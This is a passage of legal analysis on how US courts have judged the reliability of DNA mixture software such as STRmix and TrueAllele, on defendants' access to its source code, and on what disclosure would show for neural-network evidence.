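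In 2019, Judge Janet Neff of the Western District of Michigan excluded the result in *United States v. Gissantaner*. She focused on the laboratory's failure to validate the software properly for a sample this complex, according to Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020), an account of a brief that evidence scholars filed in the appeal. The laboratory's summary of its tests mentioned no mixture that combined so small a share with so little DNA. It later supplied a list of similar mixtures it had tested, but without the likelihood ratios or false positive rates that would have shown how well the program performed on them.

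The Sixth Circuit reversed Neff's ruling. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), Judge Jeffrey Sutton pointed to tests on samples harder than the one from the gun. In one mixture, a contributor supplied only 4% of the DNA, and in another, a contributor left only 26 picograms. The supplementary list included a laboratory mixture with a share of 3.2% and 32 picograms, and a mixture from a closed case with 4% and 10 picograms. The FBI's published validation also went below both of Gissantaner's figures. Sutton held that the defence could raise the missing ratios in cross-examination, and that if Neff wanted more data, she should have accepted the government's offer to provide it.

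The decision is defensible because the tests did cover the sample. But a court also needs to know whether the test results were accurate, since a laboratory can test a 3.2% mixture and get a bad answer. On that point, Sutton had the laboratory's general statement that known contributors received significant ratios and non-contributors did not. The figures for the mixtures most like this one would have been better evidence, and the government may have had them.

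Sutton also found it puzzling to trust STRmix's estimate of a 7% share but doubt its results for shares that small. But these are different tasks, and STRmix could correctly estimate that a share is small without being reliable at analysing it.

Sutton's opinion predates the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. He wrote that disputes about the adequacy of testing are generally for cross-examination, which is close to the approach that the rules committee later set out to correct. Because he also found on the record that the laboratory had applied the method reliably, the outcome would probably be the same today. But a proponent should not cite his opinion as permission to leave gaps in the testing for the jury to weigh.

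Neff had appointed two experts, and they disagreed about whether STRmix was reliable for this sample. Sutton discounted one of them, Dan Krane, because he was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's expert and had already worked on the case for the defence. Krane had also testified for Hillary. Few people seem to know these programs well, so judges may struggle to find a neutral expert.

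### When the number of contributors is uncertain

In January 2020 police in San Diego stopped a car carrying Francisco Ortiz, the driver, her mother and her mother's friend, and found a handgun. Adam Dutra, an analyst at the police laboratory, judged that five people had left DNA on the gun. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. The laboratory had validated the program for up to five contributors and treated samples from six or more as unsuitable. Ortiz accepted that the program was valid for five-person mixtures, but argued that this one had at least six contributors.

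Judge Gonzalo Curiel excluded the result in June 2024 in *United States v. Ortiz*, published on FindLaw. Several features of the sample suggested a sixth person. Krane, testifying for the defence, counted twelve peaks at several markers, which is enough for six people with two alleles each. Dutra thought two of the twelve were artefacts. But the driver and her mother must share an allele at every marker, so if both had touched the gun, each shared allele would appear as one peak instead of two. Nobody had told Dutra about the two women. The sample was also small, at 450 picograms against a recommended 500, and each of his three runs used about 15% of the DNA, so some alleles may have dropped out.

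Curiel also had three studies of how often analysts misjudge the number of contributors:

| Study | Wrong on five-person mixtures | Wrong on six-person mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| The 31-laboratory study of STRmix (2018) | 64% of mixtures | 100% of mixtures |
| Hicklin and colleagues (2023), 134 analysts | 95% of analysts | 100% of analysts, though some gave a range that included six |
| The San Diego laboratory's own validation (2016) | 45% of mixtures | Not tested |

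Nearly all these errors were underestimates. A separate simulation found that 86% of six-person mixtures would look like mixtures of five or fewer people.

The court needed to know how often a mixture that an analyst attributes to five people really has six, but these figures show how often analysts undercount large mixtures. The 31-laboratory study allows a rough estimate. The laboratories correctly counted 36%, or about 66, of the 182 five-person mixtures and undercounted all 65 six-person mixtures. If they mistook half of those 65 for five-person mixtures, about a third of the mixtures they attributed to five people would really have had six. The proportion depends on how many six-person mixtures the laboratories chose to make, so it may not hold for mixtures found on real guns. Still, if the chance of error was anywhere near one in three before considering anything about the sample in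 this case, Curiel's doubts look reasonable.

The government also argued that even if the count was wrong, it would not matter, because a miscount tends to make STRmix's results more conservative. It had some evidence for this. When the San Diego laboratory tested five-person mixtures with too low a count, some non-contributors got ratios that favoured inclusion, but the highest was 539, about a millionth of Ortiz's.

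Curiel declined to extrapolate from the studies because none had examined how a miscount affects the ratio for a six-person mixture. The laboratory also had a policy of rejecting such samples, which would make little sense if the count did not matter. The government had to prove that the method was reliable for this sample, even though the ratio may well have pointed to the right person, and it had no tests of six-person mixtures. Curiel held that he would also have excluded the result under Rule 403, which covers evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion.

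A laboratory's high rate of miscounting contributors may not be enough on its own to exclude a result. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal judge in Minnesota admitted a STRmix result for a four-person mixture although the laboratory had misjudged the number of contributors in 55% to 65% of its tests. Curiel distinguished that case because little about the *Lewis* sample suggested an undercount.

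In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a double murder case, Judge William Orrick rejected results from a different program, Bullet, for the same reason as in *Ortiz*. The DNA came from the door handle of the car in which the victims died. The laboratory had validated Bullet for four contributors but not five, and Orrick found too little evidence that the mixture came from only four people. The count affected the result in this case, as the ratio fell substantially when the laboratory reran the data with five.

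Sometimes the record doesn't contain enough information to make the comparison. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), the trial judge admitted STRmix results without explaining why they were reliable. The Ninth Circuit vacated the conviction and sent the case back for a ruling on reliability. One sample had four assumed contributors, but the laboratory seemed to have validated the program only for up to three. The record also didn't include the defendant's share of the DNA or the exact amount of DNA. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but a party offering similar evidence can use it as a list of facts to prove.

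### Two laboratories and two versions

Developers of DNA software change models and fix errors between versions, so tests of one version do not automatically validate the next. In New Jersey's case against Paul Caneiro, two laboratories used different versions of STRmix. Prosecutors charged Caneiro after his brother, his brother's wife and their two children were found dead at a burning house in Colts Neck in November 2018. The state police laboratory judged some DNA samples unsuitable, and a private laboratory, Bode Technology, analyzed them with version 2.5.11. The state police later used version 2.8.0 on other samples. The admissibility hearing at first covered only the older version, then expanded to include the newer one after the state supreme court sent the case back in 2024.

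New Jersey now uses a test similar to *Daubert* in criminal cases. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Marc Lemieux (2025) heard twelve days of testimony and argument, with seven experts for the state and five for the defence. In a 212-page ruling on March 6, 2025, he found that the DNA software was reliable in principle and as each laboratory had implemented it, and that it had been reliably applied to the samples. He examined the two laboratories' validation studies separately. He wrote that some samples might be suitable for "vigorous cross-examination", but that none was beyond the program's capabilities.

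Lemieux was clear that the state had to produce enough evidence that STRmix was reliable, even though the defence had not shown that it was unreliable. Sutton had been less careful about the burden of proof when he faulted Gissantaner for offering no studies showing failure at low levels of DNA. The lack of such studies can support a conclusion that the proponent's evidence already justifies, but it cannot replace that evidence.

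Lemieux treated the analysts' possible biases as irrelevant to the hearing and left them to cross-examination. "If STRmix works (reliably), then it works," he wrote. That is true of the calculation, but the analyst chooses the number of contributors beforehand, and in *Ortiz* that choice decided the motion.

At the trial in early 2026, a state police scientist testified that STRmix had revealed additional DNA in a sample from a pair of jeans, according to News 12. The jury convicted Caneiro on every count in less than five hours. Lemieux denied a new trial in April in a second opinion, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2026). Caneiro received four consecutive life sentences in May, as Murdoch reported in *Paul Caneiro gets four consecutive life sentences with no parole* (2026). No appeal court appears to have reviewed the STRmix ruling yet. The verdict lends the ruling little support,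 since the jurors heard about twenty days of openings, testimony and closing arguments and did not have to say which evidence persuaded them.

### General acceptance in New York

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has ruled on two programs under *Frye*. The first was the New York City medical examiner's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which trial judges had disagreed about. A Brooklyn judge excluded its results in *People v. Collins* (2015) after a hearing, then reconsidered the question in a later case, as FindLaw records.

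In *People v. Williams* (2020), a trial judge admitted FST results without a hearing. Williams's lawyer told the appeal judges that there was "no question" that the tests were novel, according to the New York State Courts' *Oral Argument Transcript* (2020). The Court of Appeals agreed that the trial judge should have held a *Frye* hearing, but upheld the conviction because it considered the error harmless. The medical examiner's own studies and the approval of a state forensic commission could not replace scrutiny by the wider scientific community.

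The same year, in *United States v. Jones*, the federal appeals court for New York accepted FST under Rule 702 even though only one laboratory had ever used it. The decisions do not directly conflict, because the state judges decided only that a hearing was necessary, not what its outcome should have been. But the two courts plainly differed about how much weight to give a developer's own approval.

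TrueAllele did better in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), partly because the trial judge had held a hearing. The Court of Appeals upheld the judge's finding that the program was generally accepted, on a record that included published validation studies. It also rejected the defendant's claim that he had a right to confront the program through its source code.

Neither decision settles whether a result is admissible in the next case. *Hillary* shows that a program can pass the *Frye* stage and still fail at the second stage, so a New York prosecutor in the pistol case would need to prepare for both.

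### TrueAllele in the Third Circuit

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identification. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was in the mixture on the gun, so police sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal the admission of the result. In March 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the admission in *United States v. Anderson*, in an opinion by Judge Emil Bove.

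Anderson objected that nobody had shown the state laboratory to be calibrated for TrueAllele. Bove replied that the laboratory had only extracted and copied the DNA and measured the peaks, and that Cybergenetics had run the software. The prosecutors in *Hillary* had made almost the same argument and lost. Catena's position was scientifically stronger, because a program's settings need to reflect the equipment that produced the data. But the facts of the two cases differed. In *Hillary*, Buckleton had conceded that his settings were makeshift. Anderson had not challenged the laboratory steps in his original motion and had no evidence that they caused a problem.

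The best evidence about Anderson's own sample came when Cybergenetics ran the data through five other programs that it had not developed. All five gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. This agreement does not prove that the result was correct, and Cybergenetics chose and ran the programs itself. But the comparison tested the actual result, which studies on other samples cannot do.

Bove does not say how many people contributed to the mixture, what share of it was Anderson's, or how much DNA there was. He mentions a peer-reviewed study with up to ten contributors and observes that those mixtures were more complex than this one. *Anderson* is therefore strong authority that TrueAllele passes Rule 702 in general, but a poor model for deciding whether the tests cover a particular sample.

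Anderson had also relied on *Russell*. Bove distinguished that case because the trial judge had held no hearing. He added that the Ninth Circuit had quoted a 2021 draft of the NIST review, and that the final version dropped the draft's remark about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. In the final version, Butler and colleagues still complained that outsiders lack the data to assess reliability. Bove answered that the law has never made external review decisive.

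### What judges have accepted as proof

The two federal appeals decisions show what kinds of general evidence have been enough:

| | STRmix in *Gissantaner* | TrueAllele in *Anderson* |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | More than 50 peer-reviewed articles | 42 validation studies, 8 of them peer-reviewed |
| Independence from the developer | At least 2 studies by outsiders | 1 of the 8 peer-reviewed studies had no involvement from the company's founder |
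| Adoption | More than 45 US laboratories, including the FBI's | About 400 organizations and more than 250 defence teams |
| False positive rate | About 1% | 0.005% |
| Earlier rulings | 9 listed by Sutton | 37 cases, according to the founder |

Neff had called for testing by people independent of the developer. Sutton and Bove held that peer review is enough, because the reviewers are independent even if the authors are not. Reviewers can catch a bad design or an unsupported conclusion, but they do not normally choose the samples or rerun the software, so their approval is no substitute for a study by outsiders. Sutton noted that STRmix's main developer was a civil servant, and that private companies had produced many medical breakthroughs, including COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccine comparison supports the case for independent testing, because a government regulator examines a vaccine maker's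 trial data before the vaccine goes on sale, while federal law requires no such approval for DNA software.

The error rates are weak evidence that very high ratios are accurate. The 1% figure for STRmix comes from comparisons with 300,000 non-contributors, 99.1% of whom the program correctly excluded. Most of the false inclusions had low ratios. Sutton was reassured that Gissantaner's ratio was 49 million, but a test of that size cannot check such a high ratio. If STRmix overstated its highest ratios a hundredfold, then by the calibration rule a non-contributor would still reach 49 million at most once in 490,000 comparisons, so a test with 300,000 might easily find none.

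The problem is greater in *Anderson*, where the founder of Cybergenetics put the chance of error at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody has run that many comparisons, so the figure must depend on a statistical model, and it covers only coincidental matches. A swapped sample or a wrong setting is far more likely than that, so a court should not treat the figure as the chance that the evidence is mistaken. Bove accepted that analysts have some discretion, but thought that defence testing could expose any error that mattered.

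Which scientific community a court counts also affects the outcome. Neff had given weight to criticism from computer scientists. Bove counted only specialists in forensic DNA, partly because so many sciences use software that he saw no obvious place to stop. His concern is fair, but it does not answer Roth's argument for counting software engineers too.

### Whether adoption and earlier rulings are evidence of accuracy

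Judges often cite the number of laboratories that use a program and the number of courts that have admitted it. According to STRmix, a judge in a federal case in New York observed that more than 40 US laboratories used the program and that confidence in it had "only grown". But widespread use does not show that a program is accurate. Laboratories may choose it because it is convenient or because other laboratories have it, and they used the older statistical method for mixtures for years before the President's Council found that it was not scientifically valid.

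Earlier rulings can also depend on one another. In 2016 Catena relied on Judge Matthew Murphy's decision in *People v Bullard-Daniel* (2016), issued five months earlier. Sutton included the same decision among his nine in 2021, and Bove relied on Sutton in 2026. If judges defer to earlier rulings, nine rulings may provide little more evidence than the first.

Wide adoption is still some evidence that a program is reliable. A laboratory has to validate a program before using it on cases, so adoption by 45 laboratories should mean that 45 sets of scientists tested it and were satisfied. Many rulings also followed hearings at which defence experts had a strong incentive to expose any serious flaw. And *Daubert* expressly allows judges to consider general acceptance, so they do not err by counting users.

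The reply justifies some confidence in the program as a whole, and would justify more if laboratories published their results, which few do. It is much weaker evidence that the tests cover a particular sample, because all 45 laboratories may have tested mixtures of no more than four people. Curiel made a similar point about precedent when prosecutors gave him a list of cases in which courts had let the jury decide the number of contributors. He found those cases persuasive only to the extent that their facts were similar, and none involved a six-person mixture.

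In the pistol case, the prosecutor should therefore ask the laboratory for the individual ratios for both contributors and non-contributors from its own tests on mixtures at least as difficult as the swab. If the number of contributors is in doubt, the analyst should also run the sample assuming one more and one fewer, provided the laboratory has validated the program for those numbers.

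## Access to source code

A DNA program can pass its tests on samples like the one in the case even if nobody outside the company has read its source code, the instructions that programmers write and the computer carries out. The code is often a trade secret, and courts have had to decide whether a defendant who already has the validation studies also needs the code.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division reversed a trial judge's decision to refuse a murder defendant access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett within a few blocks and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. A laboratory could not interpret some of the DNA by traditional methods,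 so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, and the program linked Pickett to both items. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company, testified for two days at a hearing on the program's reliability. The defence asked for the code before cross-examining him.

### The arguments for testing and for reading

The developers mainly argue that a court wants to know whether the program gives good answers, and that testing measures this. The guidelines that most US DNA laboratories follow require testing but not reading the code. In his ruling on STRmix in the Caneiro case, Lemieux quotes a 2016 commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, which did not consider reading source code "a useful fact-finding measure in a legal setting". The commission thought that rigorous validation should reveal coding errors, but that developers should still provide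 the code if the legal system asks for it and protects their commercial interests.

Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that TrueAllele's code would be valuable to them. Cybergenetics had already published its method, supplied more than thirty validation studies and let outsiders try the program online. Perlin also doubted that anyone could learn much from the code. It has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics, and reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

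The defence replies that tests cover only a small part of what a program might encounter. *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Lerer, 2025), the public defender's brief in Caneiro, uses an example from Mats Heimdahl, a software engineering expert. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can also lift 10, but software that handles a boatyard's records might work for thousands of boats and then fail on a red one, or on an owner with a long name, because nobody programmed it for that case. A DNA program might likewise handle thousands of test mixtures correctly and fail on one unusual pattern of peaks.

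Such a failure could be hard to notice. An analyst would know if the program crashed, but a reported likelihood ratio of 50,000 would look normal even if the program's own model should have produced 10,000, and there is no true ratio to check it against. The tests may also be out of date. Upturn, a technology policy group that filed a brief in *Pickett*, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the state had cited.

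Thousands of tests can show that serious faults are rare, but they cannot rule out that one affected a particular defendant's result. The case for disclosing source code therefore depends partly on whether reviewers find such faults by reading it.

### What reviewers have found

The clearest success for code review involved FST, the New York City medical examiner's program. After a federal judge ordered the office to produce the code, Nathan Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, discovered an undisclosed function that removed a marker from the calculation when a sum of allele frequencies exceeded 0.97. The program did not notify the user of the removal, and neither the published papers nor the validation materials described the function. The programmers may have added it after a validation study, in which case the study tested a version without it.

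The Appellate Division wrote that the software overestimated the likelihood of guilt as a result, but its opinion gives no figures. In principle, dropping a marker could move the ratio in the prosecution's favor, if the marker pointed away from the defendant, or in the defendant's favor, if it pointed towards him. The medical examiner's office had used FST in thousands of prosecutions and announced that it would phase the program out after producing the code.

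The errors in STRmix are a much weaker argument for reading code than those in FST, although people often cite them together. In March 2015 an Australian newspaper reported that a coding error had affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland and that the laboratory had issued new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. Briefs in *Pickett* attributed the discovery to code review. The court initially does the same in its opinion, but later accepts that testing had revealed the errors first.

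The program's developers disputed the account two weeks after the ruling (STRmix, 2021). They said laboratory analysts had noticed the fault while using the program, that it changed the results in only some of the 60 cases, and that the laboratory corrected its statements before those cases were heard in court. Australian laboratories report every ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion, so some of the 24 new statements gave the same number as before. A review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found that the fault had taken effect in 22, or about one in 900.

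The developers call the changes minor but don't give their size. Roth puts them at generally no more than a factor of ten, which supports the developers' description when the ratio is very large. But a tenfold change could also reduce a ratio of 500 to 50, and a jury might reasonably treat those two ratios differently.

By 2021 the developers had listed 14 coding faults in released versions of STRmix, and they explained how each came to light:

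| How the fault came to light | Found by users | Found by the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed an unusual result | 2 | 1 |
| Someone recalculated the program's intermediate steps | 3 | 8 |
| An outside expert read the code | 0 | 0 |

Outside experts had inspected the code three times by then. According to STRmix, some of the 14 faults were present during those inspections, and nobody spotted them. That supports the developers' claim that reading the code finds few errors, but it also means that a clean review is weak evidence that the code has no faults.

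The table doesn't entirely support relying on ordinary validation studies either. Most of the faults appeared only when someone checked the program's intermediate calculations, and these studies only compare its final answers with the known contributors. Lemieux describes how a criminologist at the California Department of Justice found three coding errors by working through the intermediate calculations. STRmix records these calculations in its output, so a defence expert can check them without seeing any code. Nobody can check every step of a run by hand, but an expert could concentrate on the markers that contribute most to the ratio.

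In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the manufacturer Draeger to disclose the code of its Alcotest 7110 breath tester for independent review. According to a brief by the state's association of defence lawyers in *Pickett*, the review found two errors that affected how prosecutors had used the results. One could produce a wrong reading when a driver's first two breath samples disagreed and the device needed a third. Most tests never ran that part of the code. The court still found the device reliable enough to use, subject to conditions that included correcting this fault.

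Heimdahl and another computer scientist, Jeanna Matthews, told the Appellate Division in a brief that reviewers had found thousands of faults in the code of breath testers. Such totals call for caution because engineers count clumsy or risky code as a fault even if it never changes an answer. The brief also said that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in a year. When Heimdahl later testified in Caneiro, Lemieux found that cross-examination had shown his account of the breath-test litigation to be inaccurate. The New Jersey case at issue concerned the calibration of the devices.

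### From *Chubbs* to *Pickett*

For years courts refused to order Cybergenetics to disclose TrueAllele's code. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court reasoned that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code, and later courts followed it. The Pennsylvania court cited two peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele but did not mention that Perlin had co-written both.

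A California trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code and excluded the program's results when the company refused. The appeals court reversed in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), holding that the defendant had not shown why he needed the code to challenge the program. It is hard to identify a likely fault in code one has never seen, but the court had a reason to ask for more than a general suspicion, since any defendant could point out that software sometimes has bugs.

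Cybergenetics keeps a list of such rulings, including another refusal in Missouri. By 2021 the Appellate Division had counted eighteen courts that rejected calls for independent review of the code, but it gave the number little weight. Later courts had relied on *Foley* without examining its reasoning, creating what the judges called a "house of cards", and none had considered whether TrueAllele's code correctly carried out its method.

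John Wakefield, whose New York case also involved TrueAllele, based his claim on the Confrontation Clause. He argued that the program was in effect a witness against him and that he needed its code to confront it. In 2019, an intermediate appeals court held that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, so the clause applied. But the court rejected his claim because it treated Perlin as the person making the statement, and Wakefield had been able to cross-examine him. The state's highest court also rejected the claim in 2022.

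This reasoning is most convincing when the programmer testifies. Even then, Perlin could explain only what he had intended the code to do, and questioning him could not reveal a mistake he did not know he had made. If a laboratory analyst presents the result instead, the defendant can ask her how she ran the program, but she may know nothing about how it works.

The Appellate Division in *Pickett* did not decide the confrontation question. It relied on the defendant's right to a fair hearing and on the judge's duty to screen scientific evidence. Under its ruling, the company must first show that the code is a trade secret, and the defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers:

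- whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from an expert
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- any other factors particular to the case

*State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), an earlier New Jersey case, shows what the first factor requires. The same court set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind BULLETTRAX, a three-dimensional bullet-imaging system, because nothing in the record explained why the defence needed them. Pickett, by contrast, had a 24-page declaration from Adams describing what he would examine and why. He asked for the version of the code used in his case, together with design documents, test records, bug reports and a change history. Those documents can be as useful as the code because they show an expert where earlier problems occurred.

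On the fourth factor, the judges noted that there is no true likelihood ratio. A laboratory can compare a breath test with a blood sample, but it has no equivalent check for a DNA program. The judges thought examining the code was the closest substitute. They also noted that prosecutors would need the same access if a defendant used TrueAllele to prove innocence.

*Pickett* appears to have been the first US appeals court decision to order such disclosure, according to Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial*. The judges did not find any fault in TrueAllele and acknowledged that errors in other programs did not prove that it had any.

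The result seems right, even though the opinion overstates what code review had found in STRmix. FST and the Alcotest are enough to show that reading code can expose faults that tests have missed, and the state's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. But the judges went too far in suggesting that no court could realistically find a program reliable without code review, since most of the known faults in STRmix were found in other ways.

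### The terms of a protective order

A protective order lets one side examine confidential material and sets penalties for misusing it. By the time *Pickett* reached the Appellate Division, both sides accepted that some order of this kind would be necessary. They disagreed about its terms:

| | The prosecution and Cybergenetics | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Handwritten only, with no copies or photographs | Notes, short excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
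| Tools | Viewing the code on a computer they supplied | Use of any software the expert needed, on a stand-alone computer |
| Supervision | Someone watches the inspection | No requirement for supervision |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million, even for negligence, and $3 million in insurance | Civil and criminal penalties for a wilful breach |

The conditions of access can decide whether a review is worth doing. An expert who cannot compile the code into a working program has to guess what it will do. Copying code by hand is slow and introduces mistakes. Adams also objected to a ban on email, because he would need to consult biologists and statisticians about what he found. He doubted that any expert would accept unlimited liability for a breach.

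The Appellate Division left the final terms to the trial judge but clearly preferred the defence's version. It compared the prosecution's terms with a model order that a federal court in California uses in patent cases, where the parties are often direct competitors. That order allows experts to print portions of code and contains no automatic fine. An order that adequately protects software companies from competitors should usually also protect them when a public defender's expert examines their code.

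Both sides in *Pickett* agreed to exclude anyone who worked on competing software. This is reasonable, but it excludes many of the people who understand DNA programs best. A defendant may have to choose between a software engineer who knows little about DNA and a DNA specialist who has never reviewed code.

### The review in Caneiro

Two laboratories in Caneiro had used different versions of STRmix, and the defence obtained the code for both under negotiated orders. Adams spent three days examining the older version in November 2022. He could not build a working copy, so he could not watch it run or confirm that this code had produced the results. The defence also had access to the newer version in May 2024.

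Paul Martin, a computer scientist, examined both versions. He thought the code was "quite good" and found no bugs. He noticed that only the newer version had a safeguard against numbers too large for the space the computer allots to them. But his assignment was to assess the general quality of the code, and he testified that he had not been "bug hunting".

Lemieux blamed the defence for the limits of these reviews. Adams had not told the court or the developers that he was still stuck, and eight months passed before he submitted his report. When Martin ran into problems, he asked the developers for help and received it. Lerer answered that fault did not matter because the reviews were limited either way. She is right about what the reviews can prove, because a three-day inspection of code that the expert cannot run provides little assurance that the code is correct. But a defendant who calls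 the review inadequate will be more persuasive if the expert complained at the time.

Adams declined to review the newer version. He said that brief, restricted reviews could not be effective, yet people cited them as evidence that STRmix was reliable. Confidentiality terms prevented him from answering such claims in public. Such terms are a serious problem when access is granted case by case, because each new defendant may have to pay for a review that earlier experts have already done but whose findings they cannot share.

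### Independent verification and validation

Lerer argued that even a thorough review by a defence expert could not replace independent verification and validation. In software engineering, verification means checking that a program meets its written specifications, and validation means checking that it does what the people affected by it need. This is broader than a DNA laboratory's validation study. People outside the development team examine the design, code and tests throughout the program's development.

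The main standard for this process, IEEE 1012, comes from a professional engineering body. It assigns software to one of four levels according to the harm a failure could cause. Adams placed STRmix at the highest level because a wrong result could deprive someone of their liberty. Buckleton, the STRmix developer, was willing to treat it as between the third and fourth levels but did not accept that the standard required this.

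Lerer gave several reasons why a defence review is inadequate. Verification and validation can take up to half of a software development budget, far more than a public defender can spend on one case. Testers also need a detailed statement of what the program should do, and STRmix's developers wrote theirs only after Adams had criticized the lack of one. Lerer argued that tests on known DNA mixtures do not make up for these problems, because nobody records which parts of the code they exercise. The developers said they had tested 85% of the code, but two defence experts saw no evidence for that figure.

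Lerer also wanted defendants and judges to have a say in STRmix's design. For example, when an allele may be missing from a sample, the program uses one stand-in for all the alleles it could be, which saves time but loses some accuracy. To check whether the program's random search has settled on an answer, the developers apply a test less strictly than its inventors recommended. Without claiming that these choices were wrong, Lerer argued that laboratories have less reason to insist on accuracy because they buy the software but defendants suffer if it fails.

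The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) answered that "STRmix works" and that its record mattered more than its paperwork. It reported that 89 US laboratory systems had validated the program themselves and were using it. Buckleton testified that his team had made more than 9 billion comparisons with people who had not contributed to a mixture. He had no evidence that any of the 15 coding faults known by then had produced a large ratio for such a person. In response to complaints that the developers had taken part in most of the research, the office asked who else would have done so much work.

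The 9 billion comparisons tested the code less thoroughly than their number suggests. In the 31-laboratory study, the developers got 10,000 comparisons from each mixture. If they reached 9 billion in a similar way, the program's most complicated step, working out the possible genotypes in a mixture, ran far fewer than 9 billion times. Buckleton had published only a little over 100 million of the comparisons, about 1%. The comparisons are good evidence that the program rarely implicates the wrong person, but they would not reveal a fault that moderately inflated the ratio for someone who had contributed to the mixture.

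Lemieux sided with the state. He found that no rule required STRmix to comply with IEEE 1012 and that the standard is voluntary. He wrote that following the recommended steps in the right order does not show how well anyone carried them out. He also distinguished STRmix from the software in aircraft or nuclear reactors. When those systems fail, people may be hurt before anyone can intervene, but a DNA result must first face cross-examination and a jury.

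His first argument is strong. A court has to decide whether the output is reliable, and a well-tested program with poor documentation may be more accurate than a well-documented but untested one. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. A jury can protect a defendant from a false ratio only if someone discovers that it is false, and an error of the kind Lerer described would look like an ordinary result. Independent verification would be good evidence of reliability, but Lemieux was right not to make it a condition of admission. If he had, the court would have had to exclude STRmix regardless of its test results, even though Adams himself thought STRmix came closer to the standard than any other program of its kind.

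### Other ways to examine a program

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognize a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, because protective orders already give companies enough protection. Defendants want the information to contest the charges and are seldom business competitors. *Pickett* supports her argument. The parties had agreed in principle that the defence could see the code, but they spent months arguing about the conditions. Even without the privilege, defendants would need funding for an expert, and a judge could still refuse a request that seemed irrelevant.

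Developers could also license the running program to independent researchers. A research team can test far more samples than an expert in a single case, and can publish results that every later defendant can use. This already happens to some extent. Lemieux counted more than one hundred peer-reviewed articles related to STRmix, 17 of them written without any of its three main developers. But if a company can choose the researchers or stop them from publishing, their results will not be much more independent than its own.

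In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Rediet Abebe, Moritz Hardt and colleagues, including Wexler, propose that the defence test the running program on inputs close to those in the case and search for conditions in which it fails. For the pistol swab, an expert could make mixtures with a similar amount of DNA in similar proportions. She could then vary the number of contributors, remove a faint peak or add a relative, and see when the program starts to implicate people whose DNA is not in the mixture.

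This kind of testing might have exposed the hidden function in FST. An expert could change the defendant's genotype at one marker and run the program again. The likelihood ratio should change, so if it stayed exactly the same, she would know that the program was ignoring the marker, even without seeing the code. But she would have to try a marker that triggered the function, and without the code she might not know which one to try.

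Adversarial testing and code review work best together. An expert can read the code to find which unusual conditions the programmers treated differently, then run the program to see whether those conditions matter. If a defendant can have only the code or the running program, the program is usually more useful, because it can show how much a suspected problem changes the result in the defendant's case. The expert also needs permission to run it many times and keep the results.

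In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue that the criminal justice system should use interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow from input to output. They reject the common assumption that such models must be less accurate. The evidence for their view is strongest when a model uses a modest number of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record. It is less settled for images and sound, where the most accurate systems have generally been neural networks.

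DNA programs are already partly interpretable, because their developers publish the statistical models and some programs record their intermediate steps. An interpretable model can still contain a coding error or rest on a poor assumption, but both are easier to find if an expert can follow the calculation.

### What the code of a neural network would show

The disputes so far concern programs whose rules were written by people. In FST, the instruction to drop a marker was in the code, where Adams could read it. Most current face recognition systems and all major chatbots instead use neural networks. Developers write code that trains the network on examples, and training sets the values of millions or billions of numbers called weights. These weights largely determine how the network responds to an input, so no line of code contains the rule for deciding that two faces match.

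The source code would still be useful because it would show how the system prepares an image before analyzing it, for example by cropping or sharpening the face, and what score it requires to report a match. It could also reveal an ordinary programming mistake, such as a step that swaps two images or discards part of one. An expert could use the code to check whether the company measured its published error rate with the settings the police used.

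Someone who had only the code could not tell how the system would treat a particular photograph. The expert would also need the weights, in the exact version used in the case, or at least access to a running copy of the system. But reading the weights would not explain a result the way reading the FST code explained a missing marker.

A defence expert would therefore have to rely mainly on experiments. She could change the lighting in a photograph, cover part of the face, or substitute pictures of similar-looking people, and record how the score changes. A description of the training data would help her choose what to try. If the data contained few older people, for instance, she would test the system on older faces first.

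When the evidence comes from a neural network, a request modelled on *Pickett* should therefore cover the source code, the weights or a running copy, the settings, the training data or a detailed description of it, and the test results for the version that produced the evidence. For a chatbot, it should also cover the full prompt, any hidden instructions the company adds, and the settings that control how much answers vary at random. The court may have to order the company early in the case to preserve that version, because a company that runs its model online can replace it before an expert can test it.

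## Rulings on face recognition, gunshot location, enhanced video and chatbot answers

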